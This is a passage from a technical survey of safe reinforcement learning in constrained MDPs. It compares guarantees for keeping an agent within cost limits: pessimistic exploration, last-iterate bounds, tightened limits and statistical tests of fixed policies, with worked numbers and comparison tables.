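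Early in training, the margins can be so large that no policy qualifies. The agent therefore needs a policy that it already knows to be strictly safe, which it runs to collect data. In a simpler one-step version of the problem, Kitamura and colleagues prove that the search for a better policy has a solution once the margin for the safe policy is at most half its unused allowance. The factor of one half is necessary because the estimate can be too high by one margin before the agent adds another. With a limit of 10 and a safe policy that costs 8, the unused allowance is 2, so the margin has to fall to 1. The number of rounds this takes grows only logarithmically with the length of training, but it quadruples if the unused allowance is halved.

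This guarantee relies on a linear CMDP, in which transition probabilities and costs are exactly linear in features known to the agent. The only errors then come from limited data, and the agent can calculate how fast they shrink. No such error margin is available for a neural critic.

Safety also slows learning. The bound on the total loss in reward over K episodes is on the order of √(n⁵·H⁸·K)/ξ, for n features, H steps per episode and an unused allowance of ξ. With n = 10, H = 100 and ξ = 1, the bound on the average loss per episode falls below 1 only after about 10²¹ episodes.

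*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) also aims to satisfy the constraints at every iteration, but notes that with a finite number of episodes, any such guarantee can hold only in probability.

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, bound the violation of the final policy, which is the one an engineer would deploy. Their result allows data from older policies and critics that are not linear. The violation is at most of the order of

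ε + H^(5/3) · ε_act^(1/3) / ξ^(1/3),

where ε is the chosen accuracy and ε_act measures how far the policy class falls short of the ideal update. With H = 100 and ξ = 1, an ε_act of one millionth already contributes 21.5, and reducing this to 1 requires an ε_act of 10⁻¹⁰. The required number of episodes with old data contains the factor H¹⁴, which is 10²⁸.

The critic class must contain the one-step backup of every bounded value function, which is a much stronger condition than requiring that it can represent the true costs. Tran and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

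Their method is also unsuitable for keeping the agent safe during training. The critic is designed to underestimate costs, and so to overestimate how well a policy satisfies the constraints, so that the agent explores the actions it has the least information about. Kitamura and colleagues use optimistic estimates only for the reward and pessimistic ones for the cost.

### How much to take off the limit

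The agent can also compensate for critic errors by aiming for a lower limit, such as the d0·(1−δ) that Chow and colleagues suggested. They gave no rule for choosing δ, but one follows from the error bounds derived earlier. If the critic error is at most η, the agent has to lower the limit by the smaller of η + 2·η·TV/(1−γ) and (1+γ)·η/(1−γ). The table shows how much of a limit of 10 remains at γ = 0.99.

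| Largest critic error η | Largest TV distance 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.94 | 9.58 | 6.02 |
| 0.05 | 9.85 | 8.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 9.70 | 7.90 | nothing |
| 0.5 | 8.50 | nothing | nothing |

No margin can work if it pushes the limit below the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. In practice, a smaller margin can also fail. If the baseline policy has a cost of 8, lowering the limit to 7.9 makes the auxiliary cost negative, and the learned constraint may then have no solution.

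However, a margin based on errors at the original limit can be too large, because a stricter limit also makes the agent take the misjudged action less often. In the two-state example, the critic estimated the cost of fast as 0.3 instead of 0.9. When the agent kept retraining with this error, its true cost approached 3, which is 2 over the limit of 1. Subtracting that excess from the limit would give a new limit of −1. But each discounted use of fast adds 0.9 to the true cost and 0.6 to the sum of residuals, so the residuals make up two thirds of the true cost D. With a lowered limit d′, the residual bound becomes D ≤ d′ + (2/3)·D, or D ≤ 3·d′, so a limit of 1/3 is low enough to keep the true cost within the original limit of 1.

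If the critic estimates the cost of fast as 0, the learned constraint permits fast in every step, at a true cost of 4.74, however small the positive limit is. Tightening the limit works only if the critic's estimate includes at least part of the cost.

Achiam and colleagues tighten the constraint in a more targeted way. They add an extra cost to each state, equal to the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, as predicted by a learned model. The extra cost uses up little of the limit far from hazards. In their experiments, it almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. But the protection depends on the learned model, which can miss the same hazards as the critic.

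### Testing a fixed policy

All these margins require a bound on the critic error, which temporal-difference training does not provide. A statistical test avoids the critic altogether. The agent freezes the new policy, runs it n times and averages the total costs. If a run's total always lies between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with confidence 1−α that the true expected cost is at most the average plus t, provided that

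n ≥ B² · ln(1/α) / (2·t²).

In the simulated cheetah task described earlier, each run has 200 steps that each cost 0 or 1, and the cost limit is 50 per run. For t = 5 and 95% confidence, the agent needs 200² · 3.0 / (2 · 5²), or about 2,400 runs. It may then adopt the policy if the average cost per run is at most 45. A policy with a true cost of 45 would fail this test about half the time, so the test rejects some feasible policies. Halving t to 2.5 would quadruple the number of runs needed.

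The result holds for any critic, network or training method, as long as the environment stays the same and the agent did not use the test runs to choose the policy. Testing many policies requires more runs for each. To keep the chance of accepting any unsafe policy below 5% across 1,000 tests, the agent needs about 7,900 runs per test.

The test requires the agent to run a policy that may be unsafe. The agent can limit the expected cost by choosing at random, before each run, between the new policy and the baseline. If the baseline costs 40, the agent can choose the new policy with probability 1/16 and still keep the expected cost of a run at or below 50, even if the new policy incurs the maximum of 200 every time. The test then takes about 38,000 runs in total, most of them with the baseline.

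### Testing with old data

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) combines importance weighting with a concentration inequality to let the agent test a new policy on runs of an old one. The difficulty is that the weights can be very large. Suppose runs have 100 steps, each costing at most 1, and the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Testing the new policy directly with t = 5 takes 600 runs. If the new policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, a run's weight can reach 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 31,400 old runs. With probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the weight can reach 83 million, and the test needs about 4·10¹⁸ old runs.

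Thomas and colleagues reduce these numbers by capping large weighted returns. If the return is never negative, a cap can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound on the return stays valid. Capping costs directly would be dangerous because it would make them look smaller. The agent can instead treat the unspent amount, B minus the cost, as the return, because a lower bound on that amount gives an upper bound on the cost.

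This form of the test also handles missing data safely. If the old policy never took an action that the new one relies on, no old run counts towards that part of the return, so the lower bound on the unspent amount falls and the new policy is more likely to fail the test. A cost critic with the same gap in its data could estimate a cost near 0.

The method requires the old policy's exact action probabilities. It cannot compare two deterministic policies, such as those standard DDPG learns, because the old data would contain none of the new policy's runs.

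The agent can use the learned Lyapunov constraint to find a new policy, then adopt that policy only if it passes the tests. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline. Testing a small update takes 31,400 old runs, so this is practical only for occasional releases of a new policy, not for every training step.

The table compares the guarantees. Orders of magnitude leave out unstated constants and logarithmic factors.

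| Guarantee | Policies covered | Treatment of critic error | Main requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual bound | Each new policy | Fully included | Learned constraint holds at every visited state; residuals known along the new policy's path | Excess of 1 for an average residual of 0.01, γ = 0.99 |
| CPO (Achiam and colleagues) | Each new policy | Left out | Exact cost differences; small KL divergence | Excess of 1,400 for δ = 0.01, A = 1, γ = 0.99 |
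| CRPO (Xu and colleagues) | Average of the policies that passed a cost check | Included | Very wide two-layer network; fresh data | Excess of order 17,800 for a million units, γ = 0.99 |
| Conservative primal-dual method (Bai and colleagues) | Average over training | Avoided by sampled runs | Strictly feasible policy; rich policy class | Average excess of 0, with a margin of at least 2.4 after 10,000 iterations, γ = 0.99 |
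| Pessimistic exploration (Kitamura and colleagues) | Every policy in training, with high probability | Sampling error included | Exactly linear problem; known safe policy | Excess of 0, but about 10²¹ episodes to learn well |
| Last-iterate bound (Tran and colleagues) | Final policy | Sampling error included | Critic class closed under backups; accurate policy class | Excess of order 21.5 for ε_act = 10⁻⁶, H = 100 |
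| Test on new runs | One fixed policy | Irrelevant | Running the policy | 2,400 runs of 200 steps for a margin of 5 |
| Test on old runs | One fixed policy | Irrelevant | Known, random old policy; very small change | 31,400 runs of 100 steps for a margin of 5 |
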